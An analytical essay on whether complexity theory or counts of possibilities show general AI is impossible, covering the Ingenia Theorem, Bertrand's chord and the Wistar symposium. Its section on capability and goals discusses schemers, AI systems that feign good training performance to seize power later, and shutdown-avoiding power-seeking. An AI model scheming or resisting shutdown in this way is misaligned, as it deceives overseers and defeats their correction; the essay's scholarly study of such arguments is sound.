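Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be non-negligible, meaning that for some constant d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough. This is a very weak requirement. Suppose situations have 900 bits, half of all behaviours are acceptable in each, and both functions are 1/n^2. An algorithm then needs to behave acceptably only about 50.0001% of the time, and the method that produces it may fail in all but one of 810,000 attempts.

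Van Rooij and colleagues add two conditions on the programs. The programming language must be able to express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines, because anything weaker could not capture cognition. They also grant that every candidate algorithm runs quickly. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the program, and it would remain even if human thinking needed very little computation.

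### From Perfect-vs-Chance to the Ingenia Theorem

The proof is a reduction, a standard technique in computer science for showing that a problem is hard. It works by showing that anybody who could solve the new problem efficiently could also solve one already known to be hard. The known hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which the paper acknowledges is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection to cognition.

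In Perfect-vs-Chance, we can sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. We also get a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

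The task is to say which case holds. (This δ is unrelated to the function δ(n) above.) If n is 900 and δ is 1/2, the permitted advantage in the second case is 2^-30, or about one in a billion. This advantage shrinks faster than any 1/n^d as n grows.

Encryption shows how hard it can be to tell whether data can be predicted perfectly or not at all. The Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher, scrambles a block of 128 bits with a secret key. Let x be a random block and y the first bit of its scrambled version. A short program that contains the key predicts y perfectly. If y is instead set by a coin flip, made once for each block, no short program is likely to do noticeably better than chance. To someone who has samples but not the key, y looks random in both cases, and an efficient method for telling the two cases apart would break the cipher.

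This example depends on the strength of one cipher. In 2022, the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved a much more general result, which implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take much longer. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

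Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that an efficient learning method M for AI-by-Learning exists, and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. They treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours and one right answer, so chance level is 1/2.
2. They run M on samples from the given distribution, and M returns some algorithm A.
3. They test A on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
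4. They repeat the second and third steps many times and keep the algorithm with the highest score.
5. If that algorithm does non-negligibly better than chance, they answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise they answer that no program of the permitted size can beat chance.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of returning an algorithm that beats chance by ε(n). Suppose both are 1/100. Then the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Testing each algorithm on 400,000 fresh samples is enough to tell 51% accuracy from 50%, because the difference is more than twelve standard errors. If no program beats chance, M cannot return one that does. The numbers of runs and tests grow only polynomially with n, so the procedure is efficient whenever M is. An efficient M would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently,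 so the authors conclude that no such M can exist and call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

The conclusion depends on the unproven assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that algorithms with access to random bits can solve efficiently with a small probability of error. The procedure uses random samples and has a small chance of error, so the existence of M would put every problem in NP into BPP, which contradicts the assumption. The assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that can be solved efficiently without random bits. Most computer scientists believe both, and it would be odd to reject the Ingenia Theorem on these grounds alone.

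The proof also depends on the size limit. In the second case, only programs of size at most k are sure to fail, and a longer program might predict y very well. If M could return longer programs, it might find one of these, and the procedure would wrongly report that a short perfect program exists. So this reduction shows that it is hard to find a good program within a given size limit, in cases where the limit may be tight. Van Rooij and colleagues note that Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory and work with a larger K, but the theorem then concerns distributions that are hard for the larger limit. Removing the limit would also help less than it appears to, because efficient learners seem to fail on the cipher however much memory they use.

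### The 10^270 conversations

Gyges calls the whole paper a counting argument. He describes its core as the claim that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, so no machine learning system can approximate a conversation better than chance. The number comes from Box 1 of the paper, which illustrates how quickly the problem grows. One yes-or-no distinction per second for fifteen minutes, or 900 seconds, would give a number close to this, since 2^900 is about 8 × 10^270.

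Gyges replies that behaviours resemble one another, and that almost all of the 10^270 possibilities are nonsense that no algorithm would ever output. The second point does not follow from the number, because all the situations in the illustration could be sensible conversations. A fifteen-minute conversation at 150 words a minute has about 2,250 words, or roughly 12,000 characters. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, there are about 10^3,600 English-like texts of that length. Conversation is probably more repetitive than printed prose, but even a tenth of a bit per character would give more than 10^270.

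The count does rule out a table that lists the right response to every situation. No amount of data could fill such a table, so a learner has to get most of its answers from a general rule. That is often easy to do. For example, there are 10^270 pairs of numbers with up to 135 digits each, and a child who has learned long addition can add any of them, given enough paper and time.

Learning the rule can also be easy when there are just as many possible rules. Suppose each situation is a random string of 900 bits, and the right answer is "yes" if the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd, and "no" otherwise. There are 2^900 situations and 2^900 possible secret sets. But each example gives one linear equation about the set, so a few more than 900 examples are almost always enough to identify it. Solving the equations takes around 900^3 steps, or less than a billion, which takes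 an ordinary computer seconds. The cipher has only 2^128 possible blocks and as many possible keys, yet nobody knows an efficient way to learn it from examples, so we cannot tell from the number of possibilities which problem is harder.

Gyges is therefore right about the illustration, but the theorem doesn't use it. No step of the reduction counts successful programs or assumes that Dr. Ingenia draws them at random, and M may exploit any structure it can find. His comparison with autocorrect, which suggests words without checking every possible one, shows that a finished program can choose quickly among many options. The theorem allows for this from the start, and its claim is that finding the program is hard.

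### Whose behaviour the proof is about

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out a more serious problem. The argument uses the letter D for two different things. When Dr. Ingenia is introduced, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction, D is whatever distribution comes with the instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. The appendix requires M to work "regardless of the distribution".

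If M must work for every distribution, the proof goes through, but AI-by-Learning is a misleading name, because the problem is to learn any function at all from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions cannot be learned efficiently (under the usual assumptions). If M only has to learn human behaviour, the reduction fails at its second step, which gives M samples that may look nothing like human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour well could learn nothing from those samples, so the proof does not rule out such a method.

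Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, thinks the proof establishes that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, there are functions that systems like today's language models cannot learn, even though examples of them can be generated efficiently. This is true, but it leaves open whether human behaviour is one of these functions.

He also offers a reductio that replaces AGI in the proof with image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that classifying these images cannot be learned from data, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. That network was right more than half the time on the standard version of the task, which has 1,000 categories, so guessing at random would be right 0.1% of the time.

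A defender of the proof can answer that ImageNet has a fixed size, while intractability concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem. Van Rooij and colleagues do say that the problem may be solvable in practice for trivially simple situations. But the situations people face are also limited in size, so the defender would have to show that the difficulty becomes prohibitive somewhere between a photograph and a conversation, and the theorem gives no such threshold.

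The formal task is probably easy if D is the distribution of human behaviour, because a program only has to beat chance by a non-negligible margin. Suppose a program gives the same response in every situation. Averaged over all possible responses, such programs are acceptable exactly as often as chance, |B_s|/|B|, so the best of them beats chance unless every response is acceptable equally often. With human behaviour, some responses are acceptable far more often than others. If behaviours are typed replies of 100 characters, chance is below 10^-70, because almost no random string consists of words. "Could you say that again?" might be acceptable in one situation out of a hundred. If that share doesn't shrink towards zero as situations get more complex, a program that always gives this reply beats chance by a non-negligible margin. Dr. Ingenia could find a reply like this by looking for the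 most common ones in her data.

This doesn't refute the theorem as a statement about all distributions, because in the hard cases no fixed answer has a noticeable advantage. But it means that AI-by-Learning doesn't describe the problem of building a human-like mind. The bar was set low so that failing to reach it would be more damning, but for human behaviour it is so low that a machine that always says the same sentence can pass.

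### Hard problems with easy instances

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no efficient method solves every instance of it (assuming P ≠ NP), but some methods may solve many or even most instances quickly. For example, the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but researchers have found the shortest of the more than 10^386,000 possible tours of 85,900 locations on a computer chip, and proved that it is the shortest. The chip's layout is regular, and the researchers' methods exploit the geometry.

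*10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar objection to all arguments of this type. It argues that results in complexity theory mainly concern the limiting behaviour of deterministic and fully general solutions, and so have no practical bearing on what AI or people can do. The point about determinism doesn't apply here, because the Ingenia Theorem also covers methods that use randomness. But the theorem is about a method that works for all distributions, and Dr. Ingenia needs a method for only one, so the objection about generality does apply.

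Guerzhoy thinks we have good reason to doubt that human behaviour is close to arbitrary. Natural images have a hierarchical structure, and human chess players' moves have to obey the rules of chess, so we can exclude many distributions before any learning begins. But structure alone does not make something easy to learn, as the cipher shows, so human behaviour could still be one of the hard instances.

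The paper contains material for a better defence. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that human cognition is domain-general, meaning that people can apply any belief to any new problem. With pen and paper, a person can in principle compute anything that a computer can. One could then say that human behaviour includes executing every possible algorithm, even those that nobody can learn from inputs and outputs.

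Guerzhoy raises several difficulties with this repair. People have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps when they carry out a long calculation. Learning may become much easier if the data include those steps, and the problem may become artificial if the data leave them out. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message, but that doesn't count against machine learning. It also isn't obvious that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use known procedures or close variants, and the training data could include a description or program for each.

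The one-time pad also shows that an unlearnable part of human behaviour does not necessarily rule out human-like AI. A stranger who sees only the encrypted messages cannot predict them either, but we don't conclude that the stranger lacks a human mind. To be human-like, a machine would have to encrypt a message correctly when given the key and instructions. The key is then part of the situation, which makes the right response easy to compute. To repair the proof, one would have to identify something that people can do, that matters to their intelligence, and that no efficient method can learn from any realistic record of human life.

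The proof would also need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because a mathematical problem cannot be reduced to one that has no such definition. "What people do in different situations" is not a mathematical definition. Guerzhoy suggests that one could perhaps check empirically whether a reduction to human behaviour works, but the result would then no longer be a purely mathematical proof.

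Guerzhoy raises inductive bias as a further obstacle. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small patterns all over an image. This design suits photographs, so the networks are easier to train on them. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no bias is best for every problem, but a particular bias may suit human behaviour very well even if blind search would be hopeless. As he acknowledges, this is not a direct flaw in the original proof. If M has to handle every distribution, it must fail on some of them whatever its bias. But anyone who limits the claim to human behaviour would have to show that no efficient method has a suitable bias.

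Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. He accepts that nobody knows a bias good enough for training AGI, and that perhaps nobody ever will. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. That lack of proof is enough for part of their argument. They say that anyone who calls AGI inevitable has to show that an efficient procedure for building it exists and that they have it. This demand is reasonable, and nobody has met it. But van Rooij and colleagues also claim that no such procedure can exist, which requires the theorem to apply to human behaviour.

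### The argument from evolution

Guerzhoy has since added an argument that does not depend on the details of the proof. Suppose that humans are purely physical and arose through a physical process on Earth, and that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. We might have been bound to observe such an event, since we would not exist without it, but Guerzhoy finds it much harder to believe that one happened than that P = NP. Anyone who relies on P ≠ NP to show that machines cannot reach human-level language may therefore be assuming what they need to prove.

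This argument is useful against the claim that human-level language is out of reach for every physical process, but less effective against the Ingenia Theorem, which concerns learning from samples of human behaviour. Evolution had no such samples, and it selected organisms for survival and reproduction. It also had a whole planet and several billion years. A defender of the theorem could say that the problem was feasible for evolution but is far too large for a laboratory. Van Rooij and colleagues limit their practical claim to the short run, which they describe as the next few decades or so.

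That reply has a drawback, because complexity theory distinguishes between polynomial and exponential growth but does not determine whether a task of a given size will take ten years or a billion. An estimate for the next few decades would need actual numbers, which the theorem does not provide, for how much data and how many operations a learner needs and how long the situations are.

Children learn to behave like other people from a modest sample of human behaviour. Evolution has adapted their brains to this task, so they are not general-purpose learners and do not contradict the theorem. But they do show that a learner with the right starting point can acquire human behaviour in a few years. Engineers would still have to find a good enough starting point, and the theorem puts no bound on how hard that is.

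### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues reject the likely objection that language models already refute the theorem. Every existing AI system comes from a procedure that finished in a feasible amount of time, so on their view it cannot have solved an intractable problem. They call such systems "decoys", which look human-like in casual use but behave in qualitatively different ways under rigorous and unbiased tests. They expect companies to keep announcing human-like abilities and more careful experiments to keep debunking them. They cite studies in which this happened for speech recognition and for less common language constructions, and another which argued that the apparent sudden emergence of abilities in larger models was often a product of the chosen metric.

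The paper also rules out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could efficiently build good models of memory, language, reasoning and so on, and could also combine them efficiently, they would have an efficient way of building the whole, which the theorem forbids. This argument is valid, but only if the theorem applies to human cognition.

The authors restated their position in June 2026 and warned psychologists against replacing human participants with AI systems. They argued that existing systems took hours, months or years to create, not millennia or eons, so they cannot realistically have the domain-general capacities that people have. Here too, the argument works only if building a human-like system must take far longer, and the proof shows this only for a method that has to learn arbitrary functions.

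The failures that van Rooij and colleagues cite are real evidence that those systems differ from people, but the theorem does not predict failures of this kind. Its standard is barely above chance, and a system can make strange mistakes, or fail a demanding test of human-likeness, while staying far above that standard. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that existing systems fail to meet even this low standard, which is wrong for human text. Uniform guessing needs 4.76 bits per character of written English, and current language models need about one.

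They also say that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve. This may well be true, but it would also be true of a person who rarely made mistakes. A person or an AI system that was wrong in one out of every million situations would still be wrong in more than 10^264 of the 2^900 situations in their illustration. To judge whether a system is human-like, we need to know how often it errs in the situations that actually arise, and whether people make the same kinds of errors.

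There is also a danger that no result could count against the claim. According to van Rooij and colleagues, anyone who thinks their AI is very human-like is not testing it critically enough. If a system passes a test, a critic can always say that the test was too easy. That response would be fair if a proof had already ruled out success, just as we expect an error in any design for a perpetual motion machine. Without a proof about human behaviour, if a system passed a series of hard tests, that would have to count as evidence that it is human-like.

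The advice to cognitive scientists has better support and doesn't need the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues reject what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. They point out that one can sort a list with bubble sort, insertion sort or many other algorithms, and run each on a computer, on water pipes or on a group of people following instructions. The sorted list is the same every time, so an observer cannot tell from it which algorithm produced it. Even a machine that behaved exactly like a person might therefore work in a completely different way.

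## Whether a count of possibilities is evidence at all

The Ingenia Theorem doesn't depend on how many possible programs fail, but most other arguments against general AI do. Even people who reject those arguments disagree about how much evidence the count provides. Some think we can't infer anything about the chance of success from the share of possible programs that succeed until we know how the search selects its candidates. Others think that share is a reasonable first estimate, to be revised as we learn more about the selection.

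The two views lead to the same conclusion about a typist who hits every key equally often, because we know how she selects her strings and the count gives her exact chance of success. They differ when we understand the process poorly, as with the training of a neural network. Gyges, who holds the first view, compares AI researchers to an engineer, who can judge whether a bridge will stand without checking every possible arrangement of steel and concrete.

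### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024) make the most detailed case for the first view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The argument they criticize, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) had examined in *Scheming AIs*, is about the goals of capable machines, not whether such machines are possible. But their main objection applies to any count of what training might produce.

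Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the weights, each of which aims to reduce the error on a few examples. A network overfits if it does well on the training examples but badly on new ones, for instance because it has memorised the answers. Belrose and Pope offer a parody, an argument of the same form with a conclusion that everyone knows to be false:

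1. To generalise beyond its training data, a network has to compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
3. So there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

They illustrate the third step with a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair, or about 10^430,100,828. About 10^430,096,561 of them get all 992 training examples right.

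Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, but we can bound it by hand. If n problems remain, there are at most 2^n ways to choose the half that a function gets right, and a random function gets any particular n/2 of them right with probability 19,999^(−n/2). The share is therefore below 10^-184,000,000. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalise to sums they have not seen.

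Two further findings make the fourth step hard to defend. First, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, provided that the training settings are scaled to their width. If the count were a good guide, larger networks would overfit more, because they can compute more functions, most of them bad. Second, networks can compute the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks on purpose by rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data and little better than a coin flip on new data. Their weights were often close to those of an ordinarily trained network, which got 98.5% of the new data right.

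The parody refutes the inference from "most functions that fit the data are useless" to "training will find a useless one". Anyone who argues against general AI from the number of useless functions makes the same inference. But the parody doesn't show that training will succeed at every task we set. If the 992 answers had been random numbers, no method could have predicted the rest, and the count would have given the right odds.

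The parody also counts functions, but many different settings of the weights can compute the same function. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that simpler functions correspond to more settings, so a count of settings need not predict overfitting. Measurements on randomly drawn networks are relevant to the commenter's claim. The parody therefore leaves open whether another count would be a better guide.

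### Bertrand's chord

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that Dembski and Marks applied to searches, which assigns every possibility the same probability. The principle gives the right answer for dice, but only because people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. If every orientation in space were equally likely, dice would regularly come to rest on a corner. We could also apply the principle to just two possibilities, "it happens" and "it doesn't", and conclude that any event has a probability of one half.

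The best-known difficulty comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In the nineteenth century, he asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Each side lies half a radius from the centre, and chords get shorter towards the edge, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre.

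| What we pick uniformly | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two points on the circle, as the ends of the chord | If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the second point must fall on the third of the circle between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| A point on a radius, with the chord at right angles to the radius | The point must lie on the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
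| A point inside the circle, as the midpoint of the chord | The point must lie inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

All three calculations are correct. Each describes a different way of producing chords, and the phrase "at random" doesn't specify which one. If we built a machine that produced chords in any one of these ways, the frequency of long chords would approach the value in the table for that method.

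*Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that this problem affects finite sets as well as infinite ones, because the outcomes we list may not be the right ones to treat as equally likely. Strings and programs of a given length form finite sets, so the argument would apply to them too. For example, there are 2^100 texts of 100 characters that contain only the letters a and b. If all of them are equally likely, the chance that a text repeats a single letter throughout is 2^-99, or about 10^-30. But if we sort the texts by the number of a's and treat the 101 possible numbers, from 0 to 100, as equally likely, the chance is 2 in 101.

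"A random text" is therefore as ambiguous as "a random chord". If a typist hits all keys equally often, the chance that 100 characters are English-like is about 10^-113. If words are drawn at English frequencies, the chance is about 10^-34, and if the text is a passage from a library book, it is nearly 1. When the argument is about typing, the keyboard determines which probabilities to use.

There is no such keyboard for "a random mind". We could generate a trillion random bits and keep them if they encoded a mind, or set the weights of a huge network at random. We could also pick an animal, or one of the systems that companies have trained on human writing. These procedures would give very different chances of finding general capability, and engineers use only the last. Gyges concludes that "minds in general" do not exist for any practical purpose, because random sampling is the only way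 to look for one and most of what it produced would not be a mind.

### A count as a starting estimate

Carlsmith accepts that the principle of indifference has serious problems but doubts that we can do without something like it. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he imagines a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Nobody designed the town to choose murderers fairly, yet it seems sensible to give each resident a probability of around one in a thousand of being the murderer. He asks how critics would explain this without also supporting the counting argument.

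They could answer that we know more about towns than about training. One resident may be a hundred times more likely than another to commit murder, but hardly 10^100 times. We can't assume a similar limit for functions, because the addition network shows that training can favour one function over another by an enormous factor.

In Carlsmith's main analogy, Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, Carlsmith thinks we should put a "hefty" probability on Chinese. (Counting restaurants gives 91%, while counting cuisines gives one in three.) Then we learn that Bob went golfing the week before, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to expect the cinema, but Carlsmith sees little reason to change our minds about the restaurant.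 It would be different if Bob had sought out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants, because that would tell us about his taste in food.

Carlsmith argues that, in the same way, it may have been reasonable to expect overfitting before the evidence came in. Many people did expect it. Belrose and Pope mention a popular 2006 textbook's warning that infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points and that almost all of them are useless for predicting further points. For example, the curve y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) passes through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) for every value of c. At x = 3 its height is 3 + 6c, so only c = 0 continues the straight line. Without knowing how a method chooses c, we would have no strong reason to expect the line.

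But a count is only useful as a starting estimate if we are unsure how the selection works. Suppose a researcher is certain that training draws uniformly from all functions that fit the 992 examples of addition. The answers to different problems are then independent, so even if the network got a million new sums right, she would still have to give it a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting the next one right. If she is instead 99% certain, and thinks there is a 1% chance that training finds the rule for addition, a single correct answer to a new sum will raise that 1% to about 99.5%.

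Before the test, the less certain researcher's estimate that the network would generalise was about 1%, not 10^-184,000,000. Her estimate came from her doubt about the process and hardly depended on the size of the space. Likewise, someone may reasonably start out sceptical of general AI because most programs do nothing useful, but to turn the count into a probability of 10^-1,000, they must be almost completely certain that the search is no better than a blind draw.

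Commenters on the essay disagree about whether the revised estimate is still a counting argument. One defends counting by saying that we can multiply the number of possibilities of each kind by their relative probability. Another replies that the conclusion then depends on the probabilities rather than the count. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The two views also differ less than the essay's title suggests, because Belrose says it is fine to call a negligible amount of evidence "no evidence".

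### Capability and goals

Belrose and Pope set out to refute an argument about what Carlsmith calls schemers, which are AI systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose that engineers reward a system for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, it must have a specific goal, such as the coins, the reward itself or something closely linked to them. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, since any of these long-term goals might give it a reason to collect coins for now. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

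Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it. He finds a "hazy" version more persuasive. On that version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this version is informal and unprincipled. Belrose and Pope reply that one could have said the same about overfitting, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

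Rejecting the count against capability may seem to require rejecting this one too. Carlsmith himself compares careless counting to the claim that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each goal that is not schemer-like. If each training step can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to offset this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

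Training can only separate two kinds of system if it favours one over the other. It rewards capability directly, because a system that cannot do the task gets a lower score. But a competent schemer and an honest system may get the same score, so even a million steps of training might not separate them. We can therefore consistently reject the counting argument against capability and still take the one about goals seriously. The argument about goals needs the further premise that, among goals that earn the same reward, training does not strongly favour some over others.

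Belrose and Pope dispute this premise. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Carlsmith also thinks the extra reasoning a schemer needs counts against it, though he is not sure how much. But he doesn't think the absence of overfitting is decisive, since a schemer can pursue the same goal in training and afterwards. He would rather critics argue from direct evidence that training disfavours schemers, if there is any, than from the general faults of counting arguments.

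A commenter on the essay cites an experiment showing that training can distinguish between goals when the examples do. Researchers trained a system on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the problem disappeared. A vast number of other strategies would also have fitted those episodes, so anyone simply counting them would have predicted failure. Another commenter notes that this remedy may not work against a schemer, which would collect the coin wherever it was, but adds that such planning is far beyond a system of this kind.

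Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the number of harmful goals is irrelevant if an agent learns its values. He is responding to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that "most" ways of shuffling an agent's values among the possible outcomes favour keeping its options open. Suppose someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffle this person's values among the four outcomes, a crime ranks first in 18 of the 24 arrangements. But moral learning does not shuffle values, so the person's preference for helping is not just luck, and adding more crimes to the list would not make them more dangerous.

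Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes, as it does with Bertrand's chord. In Turner's model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. If we replace that state with a large enough network of states where the agent can only do harmless things, such as counting sheep, most arrangements favour entering the network.

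His evidence that AI systems will learn good values is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons, but a schemer would do the same.

Another defence of the count about goals uses the philosopher Michael Huemer's version of the principle of indifference, which applies only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If X explains Y, we may spread probability evenly over X, but must derive the probabilities of Y from those of X. If a system's goal were a separate component that explained its behaviour, we could perhaps count goals but not behaviours, and the overfitting parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such components, and regard talk of goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour. Belrose calls this reply a fallback argument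 for readers who still accept some form of indifference. Carlsmith objects that goals do explain what people do, for instance when somebody books a flight to New York because they want to go there.

### Yudkowsky and the space of minds

Gyges claims that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has built his case for AI doom around a counting argument since 2008. On Gyges's reading, Yudkowsky argues that there are too many possible deadly AI systems for anyone to find a safe one, as if engineers drew minds at random. Gyges thinks this argument has the same form as the creationist argument about proteins.

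The passages that Gyges quotes support this only in part. In 2008, Yudkowsky considered all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. He wrote that a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. This argument is about which minds are possible, so a single example can settle either claim, however rare it is. In 2013 he wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing that we find worthwhile. Gyges calls this passage "pretty conclusive", but in it Yudkowsky describes what would happen if the goals were random and does not claim that engineers would choose them at random.

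The best evidence for Gyges's reading is more recent and comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes a mature AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges takes "vanishingly unlikely" to be a technical term that makes sense only for something like a random draw. But the phrase is also ordinary English for "very unlikely", and the rest of the sentence is explicitly about training.

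Counting possibilities alone would also make capable machines extremely unlikely, yet Yudkowsky expects them. He must therefore think that training selects for capability much more effectively than for good goals, and Gyges quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". A defender of the argument could attribute this difference to feedback, since a system with false beliefs about the world makes mistakes that lower its score, while a system with unwanted goals may not.

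Even so, Gyges is right that the argument still depends heavily on the number of possibilities. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, the book's online resources give this reason why an AI would pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." This counts the possibilities that remain after training, not all possible minds. To get from that count to "vanishingly unlikely", one would have to show that training hardly distinguishes between those many ways. Their number alone cannot show this, since the networks still generalised when more than 10^430,000,000 functions fit the addition examples perfectly.

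## Whether partial success can guide the search

The addition networks found a rule that a random draw would almost certainly have missed, because training corrected the weights after each batch of errors. An argument from the count alone depends on the premise that this kind of correction is impossible or useless. Biologists and mathematicians have argued about that premise since the 1960s, because natural selection also works by trial and error. The number of possible genes and proteins is vast, like the number of possible texts.

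### The Wistar symposium

The dispute began at two picnics in Geneva in 1965, where four mathematically trained guests told two biologists that they doubted Darwin's theory. The biologists proposed a proper meeting, held at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia in April 1966. Moorhead and Kaplan (1967) published the talks and the often heated discussions in *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution*.

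Murray Eden, an electrical engineer at MIT, compared the number of possible proteins with the number that have ever existed. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, so a chain with 250 links can be built in 20^250, or about 10^325, ways. Eden estimated that 10^52 protein molecules have ever existed, by imagining a layer of cells one centimetre thick over the whole Earth that replaced all its protein every second for ten billion years. Almost all his assumptions were far too generous, yet life had found every useful protein it has within that tiny sample of the possible chains.

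Eden said that either useful proteins are so common that almost any chain of amino acids does something, or regular paths lead to them. He doubted the first, because most known proteins contain the 20 amino acids in similar proportions, which would be odd if almost any chain worked. He complained that evolutionary theory did not explain the paths, but he did not conclude that evolution was impossible.

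The geneticist Sewall Wright thought the size of the space largely irrelevant, since a player of twenty questions can identify one answer without examining most of the others. Twenty yes-or-no answers distinguish about a million possibilities, and about 1,080 would single out one of Eden's 10^325 chains. Eden agreed, but said the length of the path matters too. He calculated that the shortest path between the two kinds of chain in human haemoglobin takes 120 mutations and roughly 2.7 million generations, which he found plausible. But he expected that a population that merely moved uphill would wander, and that its path would be many powers of ten longer.

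This reply treats one of the two chains as a target that had to be reached. If both descend from a common ancestor, they would have drifted apart whichever paths they took, and nothing had to steer them to these particular sequences. Eden's path is longer because it has to reach one prescribed result, when many others would have done.

The French mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger said that if we change letters or blocks of a computer program at random, we have less than one chance in 10^1000 of even seeing what the new program would compute, because "it just jams". Selection then has no output to work on. Eden added that all attempts to make computers learn by random variation and selection had been "spectacularly unsuccessful", though he acknowledged that the programmers might have set up the problem badly.

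Schützenberger's figure of 10^-1000 cannot be right for single changes. A program of 10,000 characters in an alphabet of 100 symbols has 990,000 one-character variants. If even one of them runs, the share that runs is at least one in a million, and some do run, such as those that change a letter in a printed message. A share that small makes sense only for a great many changes made at once, with no selection in between.

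The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered with the example of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. He said that replacing one amino acid often leaves an enzyme working and may only shift the acidity at which it works best. Schützenberger replied, "I am not asking for examples. I believe you!" He wanted a general principle that explained why small changes to a gene give workable results when small changes to a program do not. The session's chairman, C. H. Waddington, told him that nobody was interested in his computers. Another geneticist, Alex Fraser, described his computer simulations, which represented an organism by simple genes with two variants each. In these simulations, recombination and selection produced suitable answers surprisingly fast.

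Schützenberger was right that selection needs some match between changes in the description and changes in the result. But Lewontin's examples show that genes have enough of this match for selection to work, whether or not anyone can explain it. The match also depends on how we describe a machine. A small change to conventional program code often breaks the program, whereas a small change to one weight of a neural network usually changes the output only slightly, which makes gradient descent possible.

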